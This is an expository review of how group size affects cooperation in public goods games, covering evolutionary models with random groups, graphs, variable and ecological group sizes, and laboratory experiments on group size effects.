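# Group size and cooperation in public goods games: random groups in well-mixed populations and neighbour groups on graphs

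## The public goods game and how strategies spread

A public goods game models a group in which each member can contribute to something that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. In the laboratory version that Hauert and Szabó (2003) describe in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, an experimenter gives each of four players $10, and each player decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally among all four. If everybody invests everything, each ends up with $20. But each dollar invested returns only 50 cents to the player who invested it, so each player does better by keeping the money, and if all four do that, each ends up with only the original $10.

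Biologists use the same game for organisms that do not reason. *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, a review by Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), starts from a colony of microbes in which some cells release a useful chemical. The chemical drifts to every cell nearby, but only the producers use up resources making it. Producers persist only if they leave enough descendants compared with the cells that free-ride on them. Evolutionary game theory, which studies such problems, applies the same mathematics to people who copy the behaviour of more successful neighbours.

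### Payoffs in one group

Evolutionary models usually cut the choice down to two options. In a group of d players, a cooperator pays a cost c into the pool and a defector pays nothing. The pool grows by a multiplication factor r, and all d players share it equally. If j of the d players cooperate, the pool holds jc, grows to rjc, and gives rjc/d to each member. So

- a defector earns rjc/d;
- a cooperator earns rjc/d − c.

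The ratio r/d, the return per contribution, is what a player gets back from each unit it contributes (50 cents on the dollar in the laboratory game above). Economists call this ratio the marginal per capita return, but some biologists use that name for r itself.

This public goods game is linear because each extra cooperator adds the same amount, rc/d, to everyone's share. Linearity is a simplifying assumption. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, quote two biologists who knew of no linear public good outside behavioural experiments. Still, most of the theory starts with the linear game, which shows the conflict most clearly.

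In a group of five with r = 3 and c = 1, each contribution of 1 becomes 3 and gives 0.6 to every member.

| Cooperators in the group (j) | Each defector earns | Each cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | – | 2.0 |

Suppose two of your four co-players cooperate. You earn 1.2 if you defect and 0.8 if you cooperate, so cooperating lowers your payoff by 0.4. The loss is the same however many of the others cooperate, because switching to cooperation always changes your payoff by rc/d − c, which here is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. But your contribution also brings 0.6 to each of the other four, so the group's total payoff rises by 2. A group of five cooperators therefore earns 2 each, while a group of five defectors earns nothing.

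Two inequalities produce this conflict:

1 < r < d.

*Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) explains both limits on r. If r were below 1, the pool would shrink, and even a group of cooperators would do worse than a group of defectors. If r were above d, each player would get back more than they contributed from their own contribution alone, so everyone would gain by cooperating whatever the others did. Between these limits, each player always does better by defecting, so the only Nash equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing only their own choice) is for all to defect and earn 0. If they all cooperated, each would earn (r − 1)c.

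Within any one group, a defector earns exactly c more than a cooperator for every value of r, even above the upper limit. If r is 6 in the group of five, a lone cooperator earns 6/5 − 1 = 0.2, which is more than the 0 it would get by defecting, but its four co-players earn 1.2 each. A player who only wants a high payoff should therefore cooperate. Evolution, though, depends on how players' payoffs compare with each other, and that comparison can favour defection.

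### From payoffs to the spread of a strategy

In an evolutionary model, a strategy is a fixed trait that individuals inherit or copy. Individuals' payoffs from the game determine their fitness, which is their rate of reproduction or their chance of being copied by others. Hauert and McAvoy use a common conversion in which an individual with average payoff u has fitness e^(wu), where w is the strength of selection. At w = 0 everyone has fitness 1, so payoffs don't affect how strategies spread.

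For a very large population the outcome follows from one differential equation, the replicator equation. Let x be the fraction of cooperators, and let u_C and u_D be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. Then

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(u_C − u_D).

Because of the last factor, cooperators become more common when they earn more on average than defectors and rarer when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) scales the speed of this change. It is largest when the two types are equally common and falls to zero when only one is left, since there is then no other strategy to copy.

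If groups form at random in such a population, cooperators and defectors face the same mix of co-players on average, so u_C − u_D is the gain from switching to cooperation, −0.4 in the group of five. The equation becomes dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x), and the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks as e^(−0.4t). The share of cooperators falls from 90 to 50 per cent in about 5.5 units of time, and to 10 per cent in about 11. Cooperators decline towards zero from any starting share below 100 per cent, and a single defector is enough to start the decline in a population of cooperators.

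The replicator equation leaves out chance, which affects how strategies spread in a finite population of N individuals. Cooperation can spread by luck, and a defector with a high payoff can die before anyone copies it. If no new mutants arise, the population eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors and stays that way. The natural measure of a cooperator's success is therefore the fixation probability, the probability that the strategy of a single cooperator among N − 1 defectors spreads to the whole population.

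When payoffs have no effect, each of the N individuals has the same chance of founding the lineage that takes over the population. Exactly one lineage does, so that chance is 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if a single cooperator's chance exceeds this baseline. In a population of 100 the baseline is 1 per cent, so a cooperator with a 1.2 per cent chance counts as favoured, although it still fails almost every time.

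Some authors ask instead whether one cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than one defector is to take over a population of cooperators. Hauert and McAvoy's formulas show that for the linear game, with random groups and small w, this test agrees with comparing the cooperator's chance to 1/N. In other games the two tests can disagree, because both strategies may have a chance above 1/N, or neither may.

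Chalub and Souza (2025) point out in *Insuperable strategies in two-player and reducible multi-player games* that when the whole population is a single group (N = d), defectors are likely to win even if r > d. Strategies spread according to how their payoffs compare, and every defector earns c more than every cooperator, whatever the value of r. The number of cooperators is therefore always e^(wc) times as likely to fall by one as to rise by one. With N = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.1, whether r is 3 or 300, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.162, compared with 0.2 without selection.

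Exact fixation probabilities are rarely this easy to get, and most of the mathematics relies on weak selection, where w is so small that payoffs only slightly change an individual's chance of being copied. The usual justification is that many things besides one game affect how many offspring an animal has, or whom a person imitates. Weak selection also makes the calculations tractable, since only the first small correction to 1/N matters. However, a result for weak selection need not hold when payoffs have a large effect, and in games with more than two players the ranking of two strategies can reverse as selection grows stronger.

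### Neighbours and update rules

So far, any individual could copy any other. In many populations, individuals meet and imitate only a few others. A graph represents this by placing each individual at a node and linking those who are neighbours. On a regular graph of degree k, every individual has k neighbours. A ring has k = 2, the honeycomb lattice has k = 3, and the square lattice, a grid in which everyone has neighbours to the north, south, east and west, has k = 4. The standard definition, as in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019), adds that all links count equally and nobody is their own neighbour. If everyone is linked to everyone else, k = N − 1 and the population is well-mixed.

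On a regular graph, if each individual organises a group with its neighbours, everyone plays the same number of games. Adding up the payoffs from those games therefore differs from averaging them only by a rescaling of w.

The model also needs a rule for who copies whom, and two are most common in the literature. Under pairwise comparison, a random individual compares its payoff with that of one random neighbour and adopts the neighbour's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wΔ)), where w is the strength of selection and Δ is the neighbour's payoff minus its own. If the payoffs are equal, the probability is 1/2. Under weak selection, with w = 0.01, a neighbour who earns 1 more raises it only to 0.5025.

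Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance of filling it proportional to its fitness. If two of the four neighbours are cooperators with fitness 1.1 and two are defectors with fitness 1.0, a cooperator fills the place with probability 2.2/4.2, or about 52 per cent.

Pairwise comparison and death-birth updating lead to the same outcome in a large well-mixed population, but they can lead to different outcomes on a graph. In pairwise comparison, an individual competes with its own neighbour. In death-birth updating, as Wang and Su (2024) explain in *Public goods games on any population structure*, the payoff of the individual who dies has no influence, and the competitors are neighbours of the same empty site, so they are typically two steps apart. Wang and Su compare the rules on a network they call a ceiling fan,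 a hub surrounded by many pairs of leaves. Selection favours cooperation there when r exceeds 27/8 under death-birth updating, but only when r exceeds 21/4 under pairwise comparison. A ceiling fan is far from regular, but it shows that the outcome can depend heavily on a detail of the model that is hard to observe in any real population.

### Why groups are more than pairs

Two-player games have an older and simpler theory, but a group game cannot in general be broken down into them. If a pool pays out only when at least three of five members contribute, the value of one member's contribution depends on how many others contribute at the same time, and separate meetings with one co-player at a time cannot capture that. Chalub and Souza state that a group game splits into pairs only if each strategy's payoff is a straight-line function of the number of cooperators. The linear game meets this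 requirement. Hauert and Szabó give the conversion, in which each player meets each of its d − 1 co-players once, and a cooperator gives the other a benefit of rc/d at a cost to itself of (d − r)c/(d(d − 1)). In the group of five the benefit is 0.6 and the cost 0.1, and four such meetings reproduce every entry in the table above. Perc and colleagues are right that pairs cannot reproduce group games in general, but their example is a three-player linear game, whose payoffs the same conversion does reproduce.

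The exception also depends on which players are linked. On a square lattice, the neighbours of the player who organises a group are not linked to one another, so some of the pairwise interactions that the conversion needs cannot take place. McAvoy and Hauert (2015) show in *Structure coefficients and strategy selection in multiplayer games* that the group game there can at best be converted into a mixture of two-player and three-player games. With two strategies, a single number can summarise a graph's effect on a two-player game, but a general game among k + 1 players needs as many as k numbers, according to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* (2024).

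Defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group, but cooperators can still earn more on average across groups. If one group in the example has five cooperators and another has one cooperator and four defectors, the six cooperators average (5 × 2 − 0.4)/6 = 1.6, while the defectors earn 0.6 each. Whether cooperation spreads therefore depends on who is grouped with whom, so groups drawn at random from the whole population give different results from groups of neighbours on a graph.

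Whether cooperation suffers in larger groups depends partly on what else changes as the group size d grows. If the group grows from five to ten and r stays at 3, the loss from cooperating rises from 0.4 to 0.7. If r doubles along with the group, the loss stays at 0.4. On a graph, larger groups of neighbours also mean that everyone plays in more games.

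## Groups drawn at random from a well-mixed population

In a well-mixed population, every set of d individuals is equally likely to form a group, so nobody has regular partners and cooperators cannot seek each other out. Random grouping is therefore a natural baseline. If cooperators do better in another population playing the same game, the way groups form there must be helping them.

### Very large populations

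Suppose the population is so large that drawing a few individuals from it leaves its composition unchanged, and let x again be the share of cooperators. One player, the focal player, gets d − 1 co-players at random. Each co-player is a cooperator with probability x, whoever the others are. The number j of cooperating co-players therefore follows the binomial distribution,

P(j) = C(d − 1, j) x^j (1 − x)^(d−1−j),

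where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. In groups of five with x = 0.4, the focal player has no cooperating co-player about 13 per cent of the time, one or two about 35 per cent of the time each, three 15 per cent and four 3 per cent. The average is x(d − 1) = 1.6.

The focal player's own strategy appears nowhere in this formula. Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, derive the fate of cooperation from that fact. Cooperators and defectors receive the same amount from their co-players on average, so only the return on a player's own contribution can separate them:

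- a defector earns u_D = (rc/d) · x(d − 1) on average;
- a cooperator earns u_C = (rc/d) · x(d − 1) + rc/d − c.

In a group of d players, each cooperator contributes c, and the total is multiplied by r and shared equally among all d. A cooperator's average payoff minus a defector's is rc/d − c, which is positive only if r > d. With r = 3, c = 1 and a fraction x = 0.4 of cooperators in the population, defectors in groups of five average 0.96 and cooperators 0.56.

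The difference doesn't depend on x, so it doesn't matter whether cooperators are rare or common. From any mixed starting point, cooperators disappear if r < d and defectors disappear if r > d. This condition depends entirely on the return rc/d that a cooperator gets from its own contribution. Without that return, cooperators would always earn c less than defectors, however large r was.

When r > d, defectors earn less than cooperators on average, even though they earn more in every mixed group. Suppose players meet in pairs with r = 3 and c = 1, and half the population cooperates. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.5. Half of the cooperators meet another cooperator and earn 2, while half of the defectors meet another defector and earn nothing. Cooperators therefore average 1.25 and defectors 0.75. Hauert and McAvoy call this an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which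 a difference that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are pooled. The reversal is possible because payoffs depend on a player's own group, while players compete to be copied across the whole population. Fontanari and Santos (2024) point out in *The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* that the "trait groups" biologist David Sloan Wilson proposed in the 1970s, to study how group life affects selection, have the same arrangement.

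When r > d, contributing increases a player's own payoff and benefits the others only as a side effect, so Hauert (2005) calls this case by-product mutualism in the online tutorial *Public goods games*. With random groups, the linear game therefore either poses no dilemma or ends without cooperators.

At a fixed r, larger groups make the decline of cooperation faster as well as harder to avoid. In Hauert's simulations, cooperators decline in larger groups as they do in pairs, but faster. With r = 3 and c = 1, the fall from 90 to 10 per cent cooperators takes about 11 units of time in groups of five and 6.3 units in groups of ten. In very large groups it takes 4.4 units, which is the lower limit because the loss from contributing can never exceed the contribution itself.

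### Small populations

In a population of N individuals, i of them cooperators, drawing co-players changes what is left to draw from. Above all, nobody can be their own co-player. The d − 1 co-players come from the other N − 1 individuals, among whom a cooperator finds i − 1 cooperators and a defector finds i. The number of cooperating co-players now follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. For a cooperator it is

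P(j) = C(i − 1, j) · C(N − i, d − 1 − j) / C(N − 1, d − 1),

and for a defector i takes the place of i − 1, and N − 1 − i the place of N − i. A cooperator therefore meets (d − 1)(i − 1)/(N − 1) cooperators on average and a defector (d − 1)i/(N − 1), so the cooperator meets (d − 1)/(N − 1) fewer. In groups of five that is 0.04 fewer in a population of 100 and 0.21 fewer in a population of 20.

Each missing cooperator costs rc/d. Subtracting this from the earlier difference gives

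u_C − u_D = rc/d − c − (rc/d)(d − 1)/(N − 1) = c[r(N − d)/(d(N − 1)) − 1].

Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, obtain the same expression by summing over the hypergeometric distribution. The number of cooperators has again dropped out, and selection favours cooperation when

r > d(N − 1)/(N − d).

The table shows the value that r must exceed.

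| Group size d | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 5.21 | 5.02 | 5 |
| 10 | 19.00 | 11.00 | 10.09 | 10 |
| 20 | none is enough | 24.75 | 20.39 | 20 |

The correction for finite population size hardly matters for small groups in a population of a thousand. In a population of 20, however, doubling the group from five to ten triples the critical r, so doubling r as well would not offset the larger group.

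In a small population, r must be higher for cooperators to spread, because a contribution also helps the contributor's competitors. Suppose N = 20, d = 5, r = 6 and c = 1. A player who contributes 1 gets 1.2 back, a gain of 0.2. Its four co-players also get 1.2 each, a total of 4.8, or about 0.25 for each of the 19 other individuals in the population. The contributor gains less than its average competitor, so cooperators decline even though contributing raises their own payoff.

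For any r between d and d(N − 1)/(N − d), then, a rational player would cooperate, but natural selection favours defection. A defector in this range lowers its own payoff but lowers others' payoffs more, which biologists call spite. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas*, Pacheco, Santos and colleagues (2009) trace the effect to W. D. Hamilton, who described it in 1970. In their example, with groups of ten and r = 12, selection favours cooperation in populations larger than 55 and defection in smaller ones. At exactly 55, neither strategy has an advantage, so a strategy held by i individuals takes over by chance with probability i/55. In general, for r > d, the threshold population size is N = d(r − 1)/(r − d).

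If the whole population forms a single group, N − d is zero, so r disappears from the formula and the difference is −c. Everyone, including the contributor, gets the same share of each contribution, so the benefit can't affect the difference. This is why r had no effect in Chalub and Souza's single-group result. Hauert and McAvoy add that Simpson's paradox can't help cooperators here, because there are no all-cooperator groups in which they could make up their losses.

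In the two-player donation game, a cooperator gives up c to provide its partner with a benefit b, and gets nothing back from its own act. Nguyen and colleagues find that a cooperator in a well-mixed population of size N earns c + b/(N − 1) less than a defector, a gap that grows with b. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) makes the same contrast with public goods games, describing the donation game as the stronger dilemma because contributors to a public good always keep a share of the benefit.

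Since u_C − u_D is the same however many cooperators there are, fixation probabilities also take a simple form. Under pairwise comparison, by Nguyen and colleagues' formula, the chance that one cooperator takes over a population of defectors is e^(w(N−1)(u_C − u_D)) times the chance of the reverse. With N = 20, d = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, this factor is e^(−1), or 0.37. A lone cooperator takes over with probability 2.9 per cent and a lone defector with probability 7.9 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for either without selection. In a population of 100, the factor drops to 0.015. The critical r is lower there, but selection has more steps in which to act, so an r below the critical value reduces cooperators' relative chance of taking over far more.

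These results do not depend on who forms the group. Hauert and McAvoy also consider a population in which every individual hosts one game and invites d − 1 others at random. Each player then takes part in d games on average, one as host and d − 1 as a guest. Cooperators and defectors both earn exactly d times what they would in a single random group, so in a well-mixed population the extra games strengthen selection without changing its direction.

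### Groups of different sizes

So far every group has had exactly d members, but real groups vary greatly in size. Peña (2012), in *Group-size diversity in public goods games*, cites heavily skewed size distributions for tuna, wolves, killer whales and people, among others.

Let S be the size of the group in which a player finds itself, and suppose that cooperators and defectors are equally likely to end up in a group of any given size. In a very large population, a defector in a group of size S earns rcx(S − 1)/S on average, and a cooperator earns rc/S − c more than that. Averaging over the sizes that a player encounters gives

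u_C − u_D = c(r · E[1/S] − 1),

where E[1/S] is the average of 1/S. Cooperation spreads if r · E[1/S] > 1.

Suppose half of a player's groups have two members and half have eight. The average size is 5, but E[1/S] is (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125, so r need only exceed 3.2 for contributing to raise the player's average payoff. With r = 4 and c = 1, a player who contributes gains 1 in a pair and loses 0.5 in a group of eight, an average gain of 0.25 per group.

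Peña nevertheless concludes that only the mean group size matters in the linear game, not the variation around it. Both results are correct, because Peña takes the mean over groups, while the 5 in the example is a mean over players. If 16 people form four pairs and one group of eight, half of them are in pairs and half are in the group of eight, as in the example. The mean size of the five groups is 16/5 = 3.2, which equals the critical r.

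If a share p_n of groups has n members and the mean group size is m, a random player is in a group of size n with probability n·p_n/m, since larger groups hold more people. E[1/S] then equals 1/m, so the condition becomes r > m.

If instead half of the *groups* are pairs and half have eight members, m and the critical r are both 5. Four out of five players are in groups of eight, so the average player's group has 6.8 members. Averaging the group sizes that individual players report would therefore overestimate the critical r.

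Peña's general argument uses Jensen's inequality. If a function curves upwards, its average over varied inputs is larger than its value at the average input, and if it curves downwards, its average is smaller. Here the function is the group size n multiplied by the average advantage of cooperators in groups of that size. In the linear game this is n(rc/n − c) = c(r − n), a straight line, so variation around the mean has no effect. When the public good isn't linear, the function usually curves, and variation in group size helps cooperators if the curve is upwards and harms them if it is downwards. The effect grows with the curvature and with the ratio of the variance to the mean.

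In one of Peña's two nonlinear examples, each further contribution is worth a fixed proportion more, or less, than the one before. The function then always curves upwards, and variation in group size always favours cooperators. In the other example, the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough to bring every member of the group a benefit b, and each volunteer loses c. Here variation in group size can favour or disfavour cooperators.

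When b is 20 times c, Peña's equations give a stable share of volunteers of 53 per cent if all groups have five members, and 75 per cent if half the groups are pairs and half have eight members. When b is 2.5 times c, the same variation lowers the share from 20 to 16 per cent. A volunteer makes a difference only if nobody else in the group volunteers. When volunteers are common, this happens almost only in small groups, and varying the sizes creates some. When volunteers are rare, it can happen in groups of any size, but most players are in the groups of eight, where someone else is more likely to volunteer than in a group of five. For a mean size of five, Peña finds that variation switches from raising the share to lowering it when c is about a fifth of b.

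### Groups that form and dissolve

Fontanari and Santos use a sociological model from the 1960s to explain why group sizes vary. Lone people join groups at one rate, and group members return to being alone at another. If newcomers are equally drawn to every group, the sizes settle into a Poisson distribution that excludes zero, which fits the observed sizes of groups of pedestrians on a pavement and children on a playground. If a group's attraction grows in proportion to its size, the distribution has a longer tail of large groups.

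People in these groups play a snowdrift game. Everyone gets a benefit b if at least one member clears the snow, and those who help split the cost c. In groups of a fixed size of two or more, defectors never disappear, because a single defector among cooperators gets the benefit without the cost. As fixed groups grow, the fraction of cooperators shrinks roughly as one over the group size.

Casual groups change this because some people are alone. A lone cooperator earns b − c and a lone defector earns nothing, and this difference can outweigh what defectors gain in groups of two or more. Fontanari and Santos show that a population of cooperators can keep defectors out whenever c/b is below p_1 divided by the sum of p_n/n over all n, where p_n is the share of groups with n members. If half the groups are single people and half are pairs, this threshold is 2/3. When groups attract people in proportion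 to their size, the threshold stays above 0.6 even if the average group size grows without bound.

How far these results hold depends again on how group sizes are counted. Fontanari and Santos let each player draw a group size directly from the list of groups, so the chance that a player is alone equals the share of groups with one member. If players instead fill the groups that exist, as Peña assumes, large groups count for more because they hold more players. Fontanari and Santos show that the limit on c/b is then p_1. This lowers the limit from 2/3 to 1/2 for isolates and pairs in equal numbers, and from 0.6 to zero for ever larger groups of the attractive kind. Cooperation in very large casual groups therefore depends on the assumption that people move between group sizes independently of how many places each size offers.

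Fontanari and Santos expect group dynamics to have no significant effect in games with linear payoffs. That is true if each contribution brings every member a fixed amount. If the members share a multiplied pool, their way of drawing group sizes lowers the critical multiplication factor r. With pairs and groups of eight in equal numbers, the critical r would be 3.2, although the mean group size is 5.

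### Groups that do not fill up

The distribution of group sizes has been fixed in all these models. In the ecological public goods game that Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli analyse, it depends on how crowded the population is, and the game itself affects the crowding. A group has places for up to d players. If a share z of all places in the population is empty, each of a player's d − 1 potential partners is missing with probability z. The player is then in a group of size S with probability

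C(d − 1, S − 1) (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(d−S).

For this distribution E[1/S] equals (1 − z^d)/(d(1 − z)). One correction is necessary, because a player who finds no partner doesn't play at all and so misses the gain of (r − 1)c that a lone contributor would otherwise make. With that correction, the advantage of cooperators is

u_C − u_D = c[r(1 − z^d)/(d(1 − z)) − 1 − (r − 1)z^(d−1)].

With d = 8, r = 4 and c = 1, cooperators earn 0.5 less than defectors in a full population. They earn 0.33 less when a quarter of the places are empty, and about 0.15 more when 60 per cent are empty. Cooperators and defectors earn the same when the population fills a little under half of the available places.

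In this model, payoffs add to a baseline birth rate, offspring need an empty place, and all individuals die at the same rate. When defectors prevail, births fall, the population thins out, and groups shrink until cooperating yields a higher payoff than defecting. Cooperators then multiply, the population recovers, groups grow, and defectors regain their advantage. This feedback can let cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely, even though groups form at random.

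Hauert and colleagues model groups of up to eight, with a cost of 1, a baseline birth rate of 1 and a death rate of 0.8. They find that only defectors survive if r is below 2.55, cooperators and defectors coexist between 2.55 and 7.10, and only cooperators remain above 7.10. Cooperators can eliminate defectors even when r is below 8 because deaths always leave some places empty, about 11 per cent of them at r = 7.10.

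If the death rate is 1.2, defectors can't survive on their own. The population dies out when r is below about 2.37, and cooperators and defectors can coexist when r is between that value and 6.53. Even in that range, a population that starts at too low a density or with too many defectors goes extinct. Near the lower threshold, the numbers of both types can cycle indefinitely, but Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli (2006), in a correction to *Evolutionary games and population dynamics*, report that this happens only in a very small range of r.

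The feedback needs groups that can be both smaller and larger than r. As Hauert (2006) notes in a tutorial also called *Evolutionary Games and Population Dynamics*, pairs can't provide it, because the population goes extinct if r is below 2 and defectors disappear if r is above 2. Larger groups can't sustain cooperators when r is below 2 either, because the game needs at least two players. Peña's result still holds at every moment, because at any given density only the mean group size matters, once lone players are excluded. But that mean now moves back and forth across r.

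Payoffs must also strongly affect births for both types to persist over a wide range of r. If payoffs had little effect, baseline births and deaths would set the density, leaving 80 per cent of places empty at a death rate of 0.8. Cooperators would then win above r = 2.55 and lose below it, with almost no range in which both types persisted.

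## What is held fixed when a group grows

When groups are drawn at random from a very large population, cooperators spread only if r > d, so the effect of a larger group depends on whether r stays fixed or grows with the group. Experimenters have tried both since the 1980s and have called both results a "group size effect". This helps to explain why some report that large groups cooperate less, others that they cooperate more, and others that size makes no difference.

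### Dividing a benefit or multiplying it

At r = 1.6, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each unit paid in when four people share the pool, but only 0.04 when forty do. Each person's share shrinks in the same way for anything that people use up as they share it, such as money or food. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups will rarely provide collective goods, because a decline like this makes each member's benefit too small to be worth the cost.

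Other goods don't get used up. A lighthouse guides each ship equally well whether four ships pass or forty. Members don't divide the benefit, so each gets 0.4 from a contribution whatever the group size. In the linear game, an undivided benefit is therefore equivalent to a fixed r/d. In the notation of the pool, r/d stays at 0.4 and r grows in proportion to d, reaching 16 in a group of forty.

The table shows both cases for a contribution of 1. The loss, 1 − r/d, is what a player gives up by contributing. The gain, r − 1, is how much more each member earns if everyone contributes than if no one does.

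| Group size d | r fixed at 1.6: r/d | Loss | Gain | r/d fixed at 0.4: r | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 8 | 0.60 | 7.00 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.60 | 15.00 |

If r stays fixed as the group grows, a player loses more by contributing, while the gain from full cooperation stays the same. If r/d stays fixed, the loss from contributing is the same at every group size, but the gain from full cooperation is 25 times as large in the group of forty as in the group of four.

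Both the loss and the gain can also stay constant as the group grows. In the N-person prisoner's dilemma, which extends the donation game to larger groups, a cooperator pays a cost and the *other* members split the benefit. If the cost is 1 and the benefit 1.6, cooperating costs 1 and full cooperation gives each member a net gain of 0.6, whatever the group size.

A player who cares only about its own payoff contributes nothing in any of these games. Repeating the game doesn't change this if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody has a reason to contribute in the last round, so contributing in the round before can't encourage others to contribute later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If all players are purely self-interested, group size should therefore have no effect, whichever quantity stays fixed.

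When r is fixed, the evolutionary model with random groups predicts that cooperators disappear faster in larger groups, because their loss grows with group size. When r/d is fixed, group size matters only if the population is small. Among 100 individuals with r/d = 0.4, cooperators earn 0.61 less than defectors in groups of four and 0.76 less in groups of forty.

### Laboratory experiments

In most laboratory experiments, the same people play the game together for ten rounds. In each round they receive new tokens to keep or contribute, and afterwards they learn how much the group contributed.

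Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, ran this game with groups of 4 and 10. Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013), in *Cooperation in Small Groups*, computed the averages from the original data. When r/d was 0.3, groups of 4 contributed 13 per cent of their tokens and groups of 10 contributed 29 per cent. When r/d was 0.75, they contributed 50 and 46 per cent respectively. Isaac and Walker saw no effect of group size as such, but Nosenzo and colleagues tested the difference at 0.3 and found it significant.

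Isaac and Walker found that larger groups contribute less if r/d falls as they grow. They compared a group of 4 with r/d = 0.75 and a group of 10 with r/d = 0.3, so r = 3 in both. Contributions were 50 per cent in the smaller group and 29 per cent in the larger.

One objection was that ten people are too few to behave like a large group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, responded with 87 experiments on 1,908 students, in groups of up to 100. Few laboratories could seat so many people, so most groups played over several weeks. Students logged in before each round's deadline and earned up to three points on their course average instead of cash. Nosenzo and colleagues give these average contributions:

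| Group size d | r/d = 0.3: r | Contributed | r/d = 0.75: r | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 18% | 3 | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 26% | 7.5 | 44% |
| 40 | 12 | 44% | 30 | 39% |
| 100 | 30 | 40% | 75 | 38% |

When the marginal per capita return was 0.75, group size made no reliable difference to contributions. At 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than twice as much as groups of 4, the opposite of what most economists expected. The table also allows two comparisons at fixed r. When r is 3, contributions fall from 43 to 26 per cent as groups grow from 4 to 10 players. When r is 30, groups of 40 and 100 contribute practically the same.

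The procedure's one weakness was that the software entered a contribution of zero for any student who missed a deadline. In the later rounds, 35 to 45 per cent of players in the groups of 100 missed the deadline, as did up to 60 per cent in the groups of 4 with r/d = 0.3. Some of the gap between small and large groups may therefore reflect how many students logged in, although staying away because contributing seems pointless is itself a kind of free-riding. Isaac and colleagues also had three groups of 40 play for cash in a single sitting with r/d = 0.3, and these groups contributed even more than those that played for grades.

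Nosenzo and colleagues then studied very small groups, with 364 students who played ten rounds for cash. With r/d at 0.3, groups of 8 contributed 23 per cent and groups of 4 contributed 11 per cent. In the first round, they had contributed 52 and 40 per cent. Groups of two or three can't play a public goods game at this r/d, because r would be below 1.

With r/d at 0.75, the effect of size reversed. Pairs contributed 72 per cent, groups of three 55, groups of four 65 and groups of eight 49. Every size started between 71 and 77 per cent, but contributions fell faster in larger groups. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that increasing group size makes contributing more worthwhile for the group, which shows when contributions start low, but also makes cooperation harder to sustain, which shows when they start high.

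### Very large groups with very small returns

Olson's argument concerns groups in which a member gets back almost nothing from a contribution. Isaac and colleagues tested such groups, with 40 members and r/d = 0.03, and contributions declined substantially over the ten rounds. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked laboratories at four German universities for *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, so that up to 100 people could play for cash at the same time. In all, 5,160 people took part, with eight groups for each combination of d and r/d tested across the linked laboratories.

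Groups of 100 contributed 13 per cent on average with r/d = 0.02 and 23 per cent with r/d = 0.04. Groups of 8 with r/d = 0.25 contributed 27 per cent, not significantly more than the 23 per cent. Weimann and colleagues therefore reject the claim that large groups with tiny returns can't provide a public good. But by the last round, contributions in the groups of 100 had dropped to 4 and 8 per cent, so a more cautious reading is that large groups contribute at first but give less over time, much as small groups do.

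At fixed r/d, size again helped. With r/d = 0.04, contributions averaged 10 per cent in groups of 30, 16 per cent in groups of 40, 20 per cent in groups of 60 and 23 per cent in groups of 100. Sorting the same treatments by r gives a different picture:

| r | Group sizes | Contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20, 30, 60 | 12%, 10%, 11% |
| 2.0 | 8, 100 | 27%, 13% |
| 2.4 | 40, 60 | 19%, 20% |
| 3.6 | 30, 60 | 26%, 26% |

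In groups of 20 to 60 players, r predicts contributions well and knowing the group's size barely improves the prediction, even though r/d falls by as much as two thirds as groups grow. A group of 30 therefore gives a good estimate of what a group of 60 with the same r would contribute. The pattern doesn't extend to groups of 8, which contributed twice as much as groups of 100 with the same r.

### Games played once

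Players in a repeated game can react to one another, which makes it hard to separate the effect of group size from the effect of the group's history. Barcelo and Capraro avoided this problem in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* by having people play only once, on the online labour market Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each player had 10 cents, and r/d was 0.5. The 62 players in groups of four contributed 3.9 cents on average, and the 66 players in groups of forty contributed 6.9 cents. The share who contributed nothing was 48 per cent in the groups of four and 21 per cent in the groups of forty.

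Barcelo and Capraro also ran the N-person prisoner's dilemma, in which a player could pay 10 cents to give the others 30 cents to share. Of the 75 people who played in pairs, 41 per cent cooperated, compared with 26 per cent of the 78 who played in groups of eleven. The evidence for this drop is weaker than in the public goods game (p = 0.04, compared with p = 0.0002), but it suggests that increasing group size reduces cooperation when neither the cost nor the total benefit changes.

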